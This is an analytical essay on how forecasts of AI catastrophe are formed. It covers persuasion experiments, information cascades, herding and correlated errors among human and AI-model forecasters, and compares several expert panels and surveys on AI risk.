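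The participants rated each kind of harm separately, so they could raise one rating without lowering another. If forecasters may name only one threat, a small rise in their concern about pathogens could lead them to name pathogens instead of another threat. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that the experiments do not show whether stories of catastrophe draw funding and regulators' attention away from present harms.

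A longer text can have a larger effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 815 people living in the United States, who answered questions about AI before and after reading. The views of the 97 who read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks changed substantially. The others read neutral explanations of AI, some of which described it in human terms, such as how it "thinks", but that wording made little or no difference. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to find ones that mobilise the public. They report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that worry about AI also rises when messages concern present harms to jobs, relationships or mental health.

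These experiments show that texts about AI can change readers' judgments, but not whether the new judgments are worse than the old ones. The change is not necessarily a bias, because someone who reads a good argument for the first time should change their mind. The experiments have no right answer to show whether readers changed their minds too much.

### From lay people to experts

The same difficulty arises with a talk and discussion held at Harvard in March 2026. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people before and after the event. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in the talk that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The median estimated probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% band to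 the 60–80% band.

Of the 15 people who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimates after the talk and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Expertise may protect people from a persuasive speaker, or the experts may have heard the arguments before. People with more and less prior knowledge had given similar estimates before the talk, which is evidence against the second explanation. Ten experts are too few to settle the question, and everyone there had chosen to attend.

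Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers, to read one of four texts. One was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and another was a *WIRED* article that did not mention extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the very different texts drew similar reactions.

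This is some evidence that a short vivid text does not easily sway specialists. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if they were evenly divided, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. It also gives little evidence about the effect of years of reading the same newsletters and talking to the same colleagues, which may be how many experts formed their views.

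Experts have an advantage where they know the figures. An epidemiologist does not need to recall news stories to estimate deaths from asthma. That advantage shrinks for events that have no statistics, such as the break in diplomatic relations that the professional forecasters misjudged, and for questions outside an expert's own field. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues allowed a specialist in cyberattacks to name a pathogen as a top concern, though that specialist may know little more about pathogens than a well-read member of the public.

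## How forecasters come to share the same errors

Learning from other people is usually sensible. A cyberattack specialist judging the danger from pathogens, for example, should consider what biologists think. But if every member of a panel learns from others this way, the panel may use much less evidence than its members hold, and they can all make the same error.

### Information cascades

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that people can come to share the same error even when they all reason perfectly. In a simple version of their model, forecasters announce in turn whether the water failure is a major threat. Each has one private piece of evidence, which points the right way two times out of three, and everyone starts from even odds.

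Ana speaks first. Her evidence puts the odds of danger at 2 to 1, so she names the threat. Ben can infer her evidence from what she says. His own also points to danger, which raises the odds to 4 to 1, so he names the threat too. Carla's evidence points the other way and halves the odds, but they still favour danger by 2 to 1, so she also names the threat, which is the right choice given what she knows.

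Dev, who speaks next, learns nothing from Carla's forecast, because she would have named the threat whatever her evidence was. He is therefore in the same position she was, and so is everyone who speaks after him. If a thousand forecasters name the threat, their agreement rests on the evidence of two people, and the other 998 could all have evidence against it without anyone finding out.

If Ben's evidence had contradicted Ana's, the odds would have gone back to even. Assuming he then goes by his own evidence, Carla is in the same position Ana was. For each pair, the chance that both forecasters have misleading evidence is 1/9, and the chance that both have good evidence is 4/9. Otherwise, the process restarts with the next pair. One cascade in five therefore settles on the wrong answer. If 101 forecasters instead wrote down their evidence privately and the majority decided, they would be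 wrong less than once in a thousand times.

In the model, new public evidence can break a cascade. Suppose an inspector publishes a test that points against danger and is only as strong as one forecaster's private evidence. The odds of danger fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and the next forecaster with contrary evidence is back at even odds and free to say so. Asking forecasters for probabilities also helps. Carla would say 67%, while someone in her place whose evidence pointed to danger would say 89%, so Dev could tell from her number which evidence she had. Dev couldn't tell this from a panel that only names threats.

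Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. One urn held two light balls and one dark, and another held two dark balls and one light. Each student saw one ball drawn from an urn chosen at random. The students guessed aloud in turn which urn it was, earning $2 for a correct guess. In the basic version, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses leaned far enough one way to start one, and some settled on the wrong urn.

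However, people seem to copy others less than the theory predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled thirteen experiments of this kind. The average player went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1, although they should have done so at anything better than even odds. Carla would have been a borderline case. This stubbornness costs the players money but gives later players more evidence.

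Most threat surveys collect answers privately, so respondents don't see one another's answers. But well-known forecasters can still influence the rest of the panel beforehand by publishing their views.

### Availability cascades

Carla knows that Ana and Ben had evidence and gives it the right weight, but people who keep hearing about a danger may be less careful. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) defines an availability cascade as a self-reinforcing process in which an expressed belief gains "increasing plausibility through its rising availability in public discourse". People repeat the belief partly because they take others' apparent conviction as evidence, and partly because they want approval. Kuran and Sunstein call activists and others who try to start such cascades "availability entrepreneurs".

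Film of people queuing at water tankers after a town's software fails could set off repeated coverage. Reporters show the film, a minister promises an inquiry, and reporters cover the promise too. Viewers hear about a single failure a dozen times. An engineer who knows that the same software runs safely in hundreds of towns may say nothing, for fear of seeming callous towards the victims. A forecaster who later looks for dissenting views will then find fewer than people actually hold.

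Kuran and Sunstein think availability cascades can sometimes help, because a campaign can draw attention to a neglected danger. Part of their theory depends on the idea that publicity makes risks seem more common, an effect Pachur found only in the American data on causes of death. Their claim that people hide doubts to keep others' approval doesn't depend on that idea, because people can hide their doubts without changing their minds.

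### When forecasters see each other's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve, factual questions about Switzerland, such as its population density. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between answers, some students saw the group's average, some saw everyone's estimates, and some saw nothing. Students who saw the average or the estimates became more confident and their answers moved closer together, but their collective error did not shrink.

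An identity that Krogh and Vedelsby proved in 1994, and that Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, apply to AI forecasters, explains how this can happen. If $n$ forecasters give estimates $p_i$ with average $\bar p$, and the right answer is $y$, then

$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2$$

The crowd's squared error is the average of the individual squared errors minus the variance of the estimates. Suppose the right answer is 10%, and Hana says 12% and Igor 40%. Their squared errors are 4 and 900, with a mean of 452, and the variance is 196. Their average estimate is 26%, which is 16 points off, so the crowd's squared error is 256. If both then adopt the average, the mean individual squared error falls from 452 to 256 and the variance falls to zero, but the crowd's squared error is still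 256.

The average changes if one person moves further than the other. If Hana moves a fifth of the way towards Igor's original estimate and Igor moves three fifths of the way towards hers, they end at 17.6% and 23.2%. The average is then 20.4%, about 10 points off instead of 16. If Igor moves a fifth of the way and Hana three fifths, the average rises to 31.6% and the error grows. In all three cases they end up much closer together, so their agreement doesn't show which case occurred.

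*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports an online experiment with 1,360 people in networks of 40. In the decentralised networks, each person saw the average estimate of four neighbours and could revise their own twice. The group average became more accurate as the estimates converged, because people with better estimates changed them less. In the centralised networks, everyone saw the same person's estimate, and the group moved towards it whether or not it was accurate.

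Centralisation cannot explain why Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues found no improvement, because nobody in their groups had a special position. Their 144 students made up only twelve groups, so the researchers may have missed a modest gain. In both experiments, the questions had known answers, and some participants had a fair idea of them. In a panel on AI catastrophes, the members who hold firm may be the best informed or merely the most confident. A field in which everyone follows the same few famous figures looks more like the centralised network.

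*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2020) studied users' forecasts of companies' earnings on the website Estimize. Users who looked at more public information, including other users' forecasts, made more accurate forecasts themselves but gave their own private information less weight, which made the consensus less accurate. To test whether this was cause and effect, Da and Huang had the site hide other users' forecasts for randomly chosen stocks and users. The consensus of users who couldn't see them was more accurate, and in November 2015 the site began hiding other people's forecasts from everyone. In terms of the identity, seeing the forecasts reduced individual errors but reduced the spread by more.

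### Whether Delphi rounds add accuracy

Delphi studies deliberately show experts the group's answers, and reviews disagree about how well this works. Woudenberg (1991), in *An evaluation of Delphi*, found no evidence that the method was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgments, and concluded that experts converged mainly because the group's statistics pressured them to conform, not because they had learned from one another. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, were more favourable. In their review, Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate judgments in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two.

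The Rowe and Wright count is fairly good evidence that Delphi rounds can help. But many of those experiments used students answering almanac questions, where some people know roughly the right answer and can spread that knowledge through their written reasons. It's less clear what the rounds do when nobody has the answer. If a Delphi study of AI threats printed its first-round ratings next to the final ones, readers could at least see how much the experts agreed before they saw each other's answers.

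### Analysts and their reputations

Stock analysts' forecasts are easy to check because companies publish their actual earnings every year. In *Experts' earning forecasts*, Guedj and Bouchaud compared forecasts of company earnings from 1987 to 2004 with the results. For companies in the S&P index of large American firms, the error of the average forecast was about ten times the disagreement among analysts, so their agreement was a poor sign of accuracy. The ratio was about 7 in the European Union, 20 in Britain and Japan, and 40 across all the American companies.

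Assume that forecasters are unbiased and equally precise, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of $r$. For a large group, the ratio of the average forecast's typical error to the spread among forecasts is then roughly $\sqrt{r/(1-r)}$. A ratio of 10 implies a correlation of about 0.99, which means the group's average is barely more accurate than a single forecast.

The ratio shows that the analysts shared their errors, but not how they came to share them. Guedj and Bouchaud conclude that the analysts must have copied one another, because honest forecasts from the same poor information should have scattered about as widely as their errors. But ten analysts who read the same accounts correctly would agree closely, and all ten would miss a factory fire that nobody could have foreseen.

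Other results in the study suggest that the analysts did not make good use of what they knew. Their earnings forecasts were too high by 60% on average a year before the announcement, and by 10% a month before. A year ahead, assuming that earnings would not change gave errors of about the same size, with less bias. Disagreement was somewhat informative, because analysts tended to be further off on companies they disagreed about, with a correlation of 0.46.

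Analysts have a good reason to copy one another. Suppose an analyst gains one point of reputation for being right along with everyone else and loses one for being wrong along with everyone else. Being right alone gains three points, and being wrong alone loses five. If the analyst thinks the consensus is wrong with probability $q$, disagreeing earns $3q - 5(1-q)$ expected points and agreeing earns $(1-q) - q$. The two are equal at $q = 0.6$, so an analyst who is 55% sure that the consensus is wrong will still repeat it.

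Gualdi and De Martino (2009), in *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?*, cite an estimate that about 75% of analysts tend to herd and about 10% do the opposite. They also simulated a thousand forecasters who chose repeatedly between their own information and the pooled view of ten peers, depending on which had worked better before. When most forecasters were well informed, most learned to copy their peers and were right more often as a result. When knowledge was spread most unevenly, the ratio of error to disagreement rose to about 5. The simulated forecasters had no reputations to protect, so a high ratio alone is not evidence that forecasters copy each other to protect their careers.

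The motive to agree with colleagues may be stronger for forecasters of AI catastrophes. An analyst learns within a year whether a forecast was right, while someone who forecasts a disaster by 2050 may not find out during their working life. In the meantime, their reputation depends on how reasonable they seem to colleagues. An anonymous survey weakens this motive, but people may still give the answer they have defended in public.

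### A panel of AI models

AI models have no careers to protect, and an organiser can question them separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four language models. Each model does its own web research. The Institute chooses the models that score highest on an index combining many tests of AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. At the launch in September 2026, these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

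The table gives the first medians for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

| Period | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The median hides some disagreement. For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The median was 6%, so the other two models averaged 6%, and neither can have been much below 4.5%. Three models therefore gave similar answers, while Opus 5 gave a much lower one that barely affected the median.

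The Forecasting Research Institute uses the models because they can forecast many outcomes without tiring and update their forecasts every week as the world changes. It also cites their record. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Institute's own forecasting test. The Institute says only that this gives "some basis" for believing that AI forecasting may now be the state of the art. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) likewise presents automated forecasts as a supplement to asking people.

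Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so competes with AI forecasters, disputes the record. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the test compares new models with superforecasters who answered in July 2024, working largely alone and with little updating. This objection is now much weaker. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

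The kind of question used to test the models is a more serious problem for AIRO. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the questions settled so far were mostly short-range, with plenty of data, and the longer-range questions were still pending. Nobody can yet check whether a model that forecasts next month well can also forecast 2050.

AIRO also asks the models how the risk would change if AI advanced faster than expected. When each model assumed a rate of progress at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose from 0.47% to about 0.67%, a factor of 1.42. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, the models of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions.

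Alexander also reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Some of the experts Alexander consulted do not think this record shows a problem with the forecasters. If it does, people and models share a bias, and averaging their forecasts would not remove it. AIRO's figures may then be too low, since its own models give a higher risk when progress is faster.

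### How alike the models' errors are

Four models count as four sources only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On another set, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

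Comparing shared errors with random choice is a weak test, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would choose them too. Still, shared errors have a large effect when models vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models labelled about a thousand items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. By the effective-number formula, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. In half of their unanimous mistakes, the models reported a contradiction where there was none.

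*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the probabilities that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, gave for 568 settled Metaculus questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. All three also leaned towards "yes".

This figure probably overstates how many mistakes the models shared. Spiro measured each error as the distance between the probability and the outcome, scored as 0 or 1. If the right probability for an event is 30%, two forecasters who both say 30% will both be off by 70 points when it happens, though neither made a mistake. Some of the correlation is therefore shared bad luck, as when the analysts missed the factory fire. But it is not all bad luck, because the human forecasters on Metaculus had about half the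 squared error of the best of the three models.

Newer models show the same tendency. Aitchison and colleagues at the AI forecasting company Mantic had five models forecast 113 Metaculus questions and looked for the best combination of five forecasts per question. The best combination used two forecasts from a model that Mantic had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, yet removing it lowered the combined score the most, by about 1.7 points, because its forecasts were the least like the others. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, although they come from different companies. The exact numbers are uncertain because they chose and scored the combinations on the same 113 questions.

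AIRO does almost the opposite and picks its models by their scores on general ability. If the results of Kim and colleagues still hold, this selects the models most likely to share errors. Two companies also made all four models. Yet the 2050 forecasts from Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, both made by Anthropic, differed by at least a factor of about three. Adding more models does not solve the problem either. In the Metaculus contest that Wilson reports, a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points per question behind the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots did.

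The problem also occurs outside language models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined models used to forecast infectious diseases. Combining them improved on a simple baseline by 34%, but the improvement would have been 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated. In one comparison of 58 models, 14 formed a single cluster with an average correlation of 0.86.

Some researchers have tried to create variety by giving one model several roles. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had AI models play experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, who gave estimates and then revised them after seeing the group's feedback. On questions about AI and ransomware, experts played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by 0.5 after feedback. The same expert played by different models differed by 4.8 points in the first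 round and by 4.4 after feedback. The roles therefore added little lasting variety, and a panel of five experts played by one model would have looked almost unanimous. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from the differences between models.

One of Lorenz and Fritz's questions shows how a shared error can look like a consensus. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give $550,000. The question was about the size of the payments made, but four of the five experts in each AI panel multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. Two models from different companies had misread the question in the same way. Lorenz and Fritz found the error by reading the models' reasons, and when they reworded the question, the estimates came into line with those of human experts.

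AI models may also share errors with people, since they learn from what people write. Spiro found that, across five subject areas, human errors on Metaculus before the launch of ChatGPT had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors. Five data points are very few, but the result is consistent with the models having learned human biases from their training data. There is less evidence that the models have influenced human forecasters. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch, human forecasts moved towards the models' answers no more than the eventual outcomes would explain, though the test could easily have missed a small effect.

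The models behind AIRO search the web, so they can also read human forecasts directly. Good Judgment cites an earlier test by the Institute in which GPT-4.5 saw prediction-market prices and gave forecasts that correlated with them at 0.994. If AIRO's models followed published expert surveys that closely, their agreement with the experts would add no evidence. So far they don't seem to, because their median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 6%, while the Institute's human experts gave 2% a few months earlier.

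## What panels say about AI threats

The human experts' 2% comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys about once a month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel includes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Institute asked about disasters of two very different sizes.

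The smaller threat was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters also thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035 and a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough expert estimate of 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

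The larger threat was a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the people alive, about 800 million, within a five-year period. Experts' estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert gave a 1% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. The figures were 5% and 10% if AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research reports that optimists and pessimists agreed that speed matters because faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before anything killed 10% of humanity.

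Someone who hears that most AI experts expect a major AI disaster could easily picture the second kind of event, but the 62% figure refers to the first.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The threshold also affects which group sounds more worried. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament in which 169 people took part between June and October 2022. The organisers gave superforecasters and subject experts incentives to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

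The median AI expert in the tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%. Months of argument barely changed either group's forecasts, so the groups did not herd towards each other.

In 2022, superforecasters gave extinction a lower probability than experts did, but in LEAP's ninth wave, in 2026, superforecasters gave a fifty-death accident a higher probability than experts did. Superforecasters may be sceptical of extreme outcomes without being sceptical of AI harm. This is only a guess, because the two panels had different members and the questions were asked four years apart.

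### Much higher numbers from the Delphi study

The 272 experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gave far higher probabilities than either panel did. They considered 24 risks over the five years to late 2030, first assuming "business as usual", in which companies and governments take no extra measures against AI risks. For 18 of the risks, their mean probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10%. It was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, meaning AI systems that could cause mass harm through abilities such as deception or weapons design, and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

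Each of these is higher than the 16% or so that LEAP's experts gave for any AI-driven event that kills 50 people by 2031, even though the Delphi scale's threshold for deaths was more than a million. But losses of $100 billion, a global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state also counted as catastrophic on that scale. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, experts had to use the highest level whenever a risk could cause several kinds of harm. The harm also did not have to come from a single event.

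The Delphi figures are means and LEAP's are medians, and this choice also affects the results. If nine experts say 5% and a tenth says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. Saeri and colleagues write that their experts diverged sharply on how likely catastrophic outcomes are, and such disagreement can make the mean and median differ widely.

Saeri and colleagues describe their probabilities as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They also say that their estimates agree with those on forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, a loose standard that estimates of 2% and 20% would meet.

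When the experts assumed "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by companies and governments to reduce the risks, the probability fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. It stayed above 5% for all 24 risks.

### Whether the rounds brought the experts together

The experts answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. The paper reports the ratings but not how they changed between rounds. The data are public, so another team may be able to work this out.

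The procedure encouraged experts to keep their answers in some ways and to converge in others. Later rounds opened with each expert's earlier answers already filled in, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. But everyone who rated a risk also read the same feedback. In an example from the third round, on AI systems that pursue their own goals, an AI-written summary preceded the individual comments. It began with experts who predicted substantial to severe harm, and quoted one who expected AI to carry out sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The view that AI has no real goals came near the end.

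Some experts argued with the feedback. One complained that others did not appreciate how often users themselves provoke toxic content, and another called a common explanation of biased AI "hand-waving". After three rounds, the experts still disagreed widely about catastrophic outcomes. This is some evidence against heavy herding, though a few combative comments are little help in judging the experts who quietly moved their answers towards the chart.

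### Threats that recur and threats that depend on the question

The table compares these panels with the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues.

| Panel | Who and when | Task | Threshold | Leading answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 169 superforecasters and experts, June–October 2022 | Give probabilities and argue about them | Death of 10% of humanity, or extinction | AI as a single category |
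| O'Donovan and colleagues, open question | AI researchers, June–July 2024 | Write down one greatest worry | None | Malicious use, misuse, misinformation |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, list | Same researchers | Tick negative effects | None | Disinformation, use of data without consent, cybercrime |
| Saeri and colleagues, severity | 272 AI risk experts, September–November 2025 | Spread 100 points over five levels of harm | Top level: over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or equivalent, by 2030 | Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks |
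| Saeri and colleagues, concerns | Same experts | Pick up to three of 24 risks | None | Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, disinformation and influence |
| LEAP, wave 9 | Experts, superforecasters and the public, May–June 2026 | Give probabilities and expected causes | 50 deaths or $100 billion, by 2050 | Errors in critical infrastructure, cyberattacks, military systems |

Cyber threats recur more than any other threat, and are among the leading answers on the 2024 list, in both parts of the Delphi study and in LEAP. These formats differ so much that no single one can have produced the agreement. However, the label covers different things. A researcher who ticked "cybercrime" may have been thinking of bank fraud, while LEAP's forecasters had to imagine an attack that kills fifty people or costs $100 billion. In the open-ended question, only 1.2% of researchers raised security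 and 0.9% raised fraud, although some of those who wrote about malicious use probably meant cybercrime.

False or manipulative information also appears in both questions from 2024 and in both parts of the Delphi study. It is missing from LEAP's leading causes, perhaps because few people can picture it killing fifty people in one event. When LEAP asked about losses from cybercrime instead, many forecasters named AI-enabled deception as a main cause.

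Competitive dynamics, the pressure that a race puts on companies and states to release unsafe AI, tied for first in severity but was not among the five leading concerns. That may be because it makes other harms more likely but is not itself a harm that people dread. Errors in critical infrastructure lead only in LEAP. No row has a separate entry for a killer pathogen, which AI leaders privately told Axios they worry about.

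Extinction may be the AI threat for which survey answers depend most on whether researchers are asked about it directly. Only 3.4% of the researchers in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues wrote it down as their greatest worry. Yet in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which O'Donovan and colleagues criticise for its framing, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording. These results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about other outcomes.

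Experts' answers also depend on the period a question covers. In the World Economic Forum's *We asked experts about the greatest risks facing the world*, experts ranked harmful outcomes of AI 31st among global risks over the next two years and 6th over the next ten.

Experts can also share a concern without agreeing on the trend behind it. Power centralization came second among the Delphi panel's concerns, at 23.5%. But in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, about 46% expected the ability to develop the most advanced AI to still be in a few hands in 2035, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. The two questions differ, because many organisations could build advanced AI while a few took most of the profits. Still, the Delphi ranking alone might lead readers to assume that experts agree on where AI is heading.

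### Agreement that comes from the design

Experts on the Delphi panel agreed on their main concerns more than they would have by chance. If every expert picked three risks, the five leading concerns took about 39% of all choices. By chance, any five risks would take about 21%, and the top five slightly more. But the order within the five is much less certain. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and the fifth concern was chosen by 21.6%, a difference of about 14 people if all 272 answered.

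#### Bundled categories

First place also depended on how the list divided up the risks. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covered malware, biological weapons and autonomous weapons. If half the people who chose it were thinking of malware and half of weapons, two separate entries would each have had 13.4%, barely above the 12% that random choices from 25 risks would produce.

By contrast, the list split information threats into false information, large-scale disinformation and the loss of a shared reality. Experts chose the last two at rates of 22.1% and 21.6%. A single entry combining those two would have drawn between 22.1% and 43.7%, depending on how many experts chose both, and could well have ranked first.

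The ranking can also count the same threat twice. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Two of the three highest severity scores may therefore rest partly on the same scenario.

The finding that only 3% of AI researchers worry most about existential risk depends on similar choices. O'Donovan and colleagues put answers about whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control in a separate category, alignment and control, which got 4.0%. If they had merged the two categories, the total could have reached 7.4%, slightly more than the 7.1% for jobs.

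#### A list from earlier lists

The 24 risks in the Delphi study came from a review that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Peter Slattery led the review and also helped to run the Delphi study. The team chose the list because it was the most comprehensive one available, which is a sensible way to avoid leaving out a known risk. However, the panel could agree only on risks that earlier writers had named.

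Some of the agreement may also be circular. About 85% of the experts had made at least three substantive contributions to work on AI risk and governance, so many of them had probably read the earlier frameworks, and some may have helped write them.

A list can hide experts' specific concerns. Errors in critical infrastructure were among the causes that LEAP's forecasters named most often, but the Delphi list has no entry for them. An expert who feared such errors would have had to choose a broader entry, such as "lack of capability or robustness", which also covers any other system that doesn't work reliably.

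#### Who joins, and what they rate

The Delphi team invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues, and 163 completed the survey. The other 109 participants came through professional networks or a public form where people could nominate themselves. Nearly all of the 272 had worked on AI risk for at least two years. People who think AI is mostly harmless seldom take such jobs. Saeri and colleagues also say that experts who volunteer for these surveys may be more worried than others.

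Views on AI risk differ widely by profession. In Field's survey, participants rated the claim that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3. Changing only a panel's mix of members could therefore move it from broad alarm to mild scepticism.

A general tendency to worry would raise the scores of every threat without changing their ranking. The Delphi study also selected raters in a way that can change the ranking, because experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields. Between 34 experts (for environmental harm) and 163 (for lack of transparency) rated each risk. People often specialise in a danger because they think it is serious, so the people scoring each risk were the ones most likely to take it seriously.

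Under pragmatic mitigations, the 34 specialists who rated environmental harm gave it a 12% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. Weapons and dangerous capabilities also got 12%, but different groups rated each danger, so the tie does not mean that any expert compared the three and found them equal. Among the AI researchers who answered the open question in 2024, 1.3% named the environment and 1.4% named energy and resources. The environmental specialists may know something that the other researchers have overlooked.

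MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, presents five risks as the most severe. Their scores were practically tied, and the uncertainty ranges around their catastrophe probabilities overlapped. The 68 specialists in competitive dynamics and the 120 in dangerous capabilities each gave their own risk an average score of 3.49, but matching averages from separate panels don't show that either panel considered the two risks equally severe.

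### What had just happened

Cyberattacks were among the forecasters' leading causes of disaster in LEAP's ninth wave, which opened in May 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release, citing the model's hacking ability. That news may have moved cyber threats up the list, but they were already near the top in the summer of 2024 and the autumn of 2025.

LEAP also asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030. In their written reasons, forecasters who expected early action took the withholding of Mythos as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level of ability, while those who expected later action argued that governments have less need to step in when companies restrain themselves.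 Forecasters drew opposite conclusions from the same story, which is evidence against the idea that news simply moves a panel's forecasts in one direction.

On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. This did not settle the forecast, because Anthropic had already released the models. But it gives some support to the forecasters who had treated the April decision as a sign that the government would act. A company gives up sales when it withholds a product, so its decision is probably better evidence than another public warning.

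By September, news coverage of AI threats was about extinction. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) described how the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had drawn attention to AI safety. Ten days later, *AI Risks* (Clark Center Forum, 2026) remarked that AI risk seemed to have "gone mainstream". The Clark Center, at the University of Chicago's business school, polls panels of economists. Its column added that cynics could see why AI companies might exaggerate the power of their technology before selling shares to the public. If the cynics are right, insiders' warnings are weaker evidence of danger.

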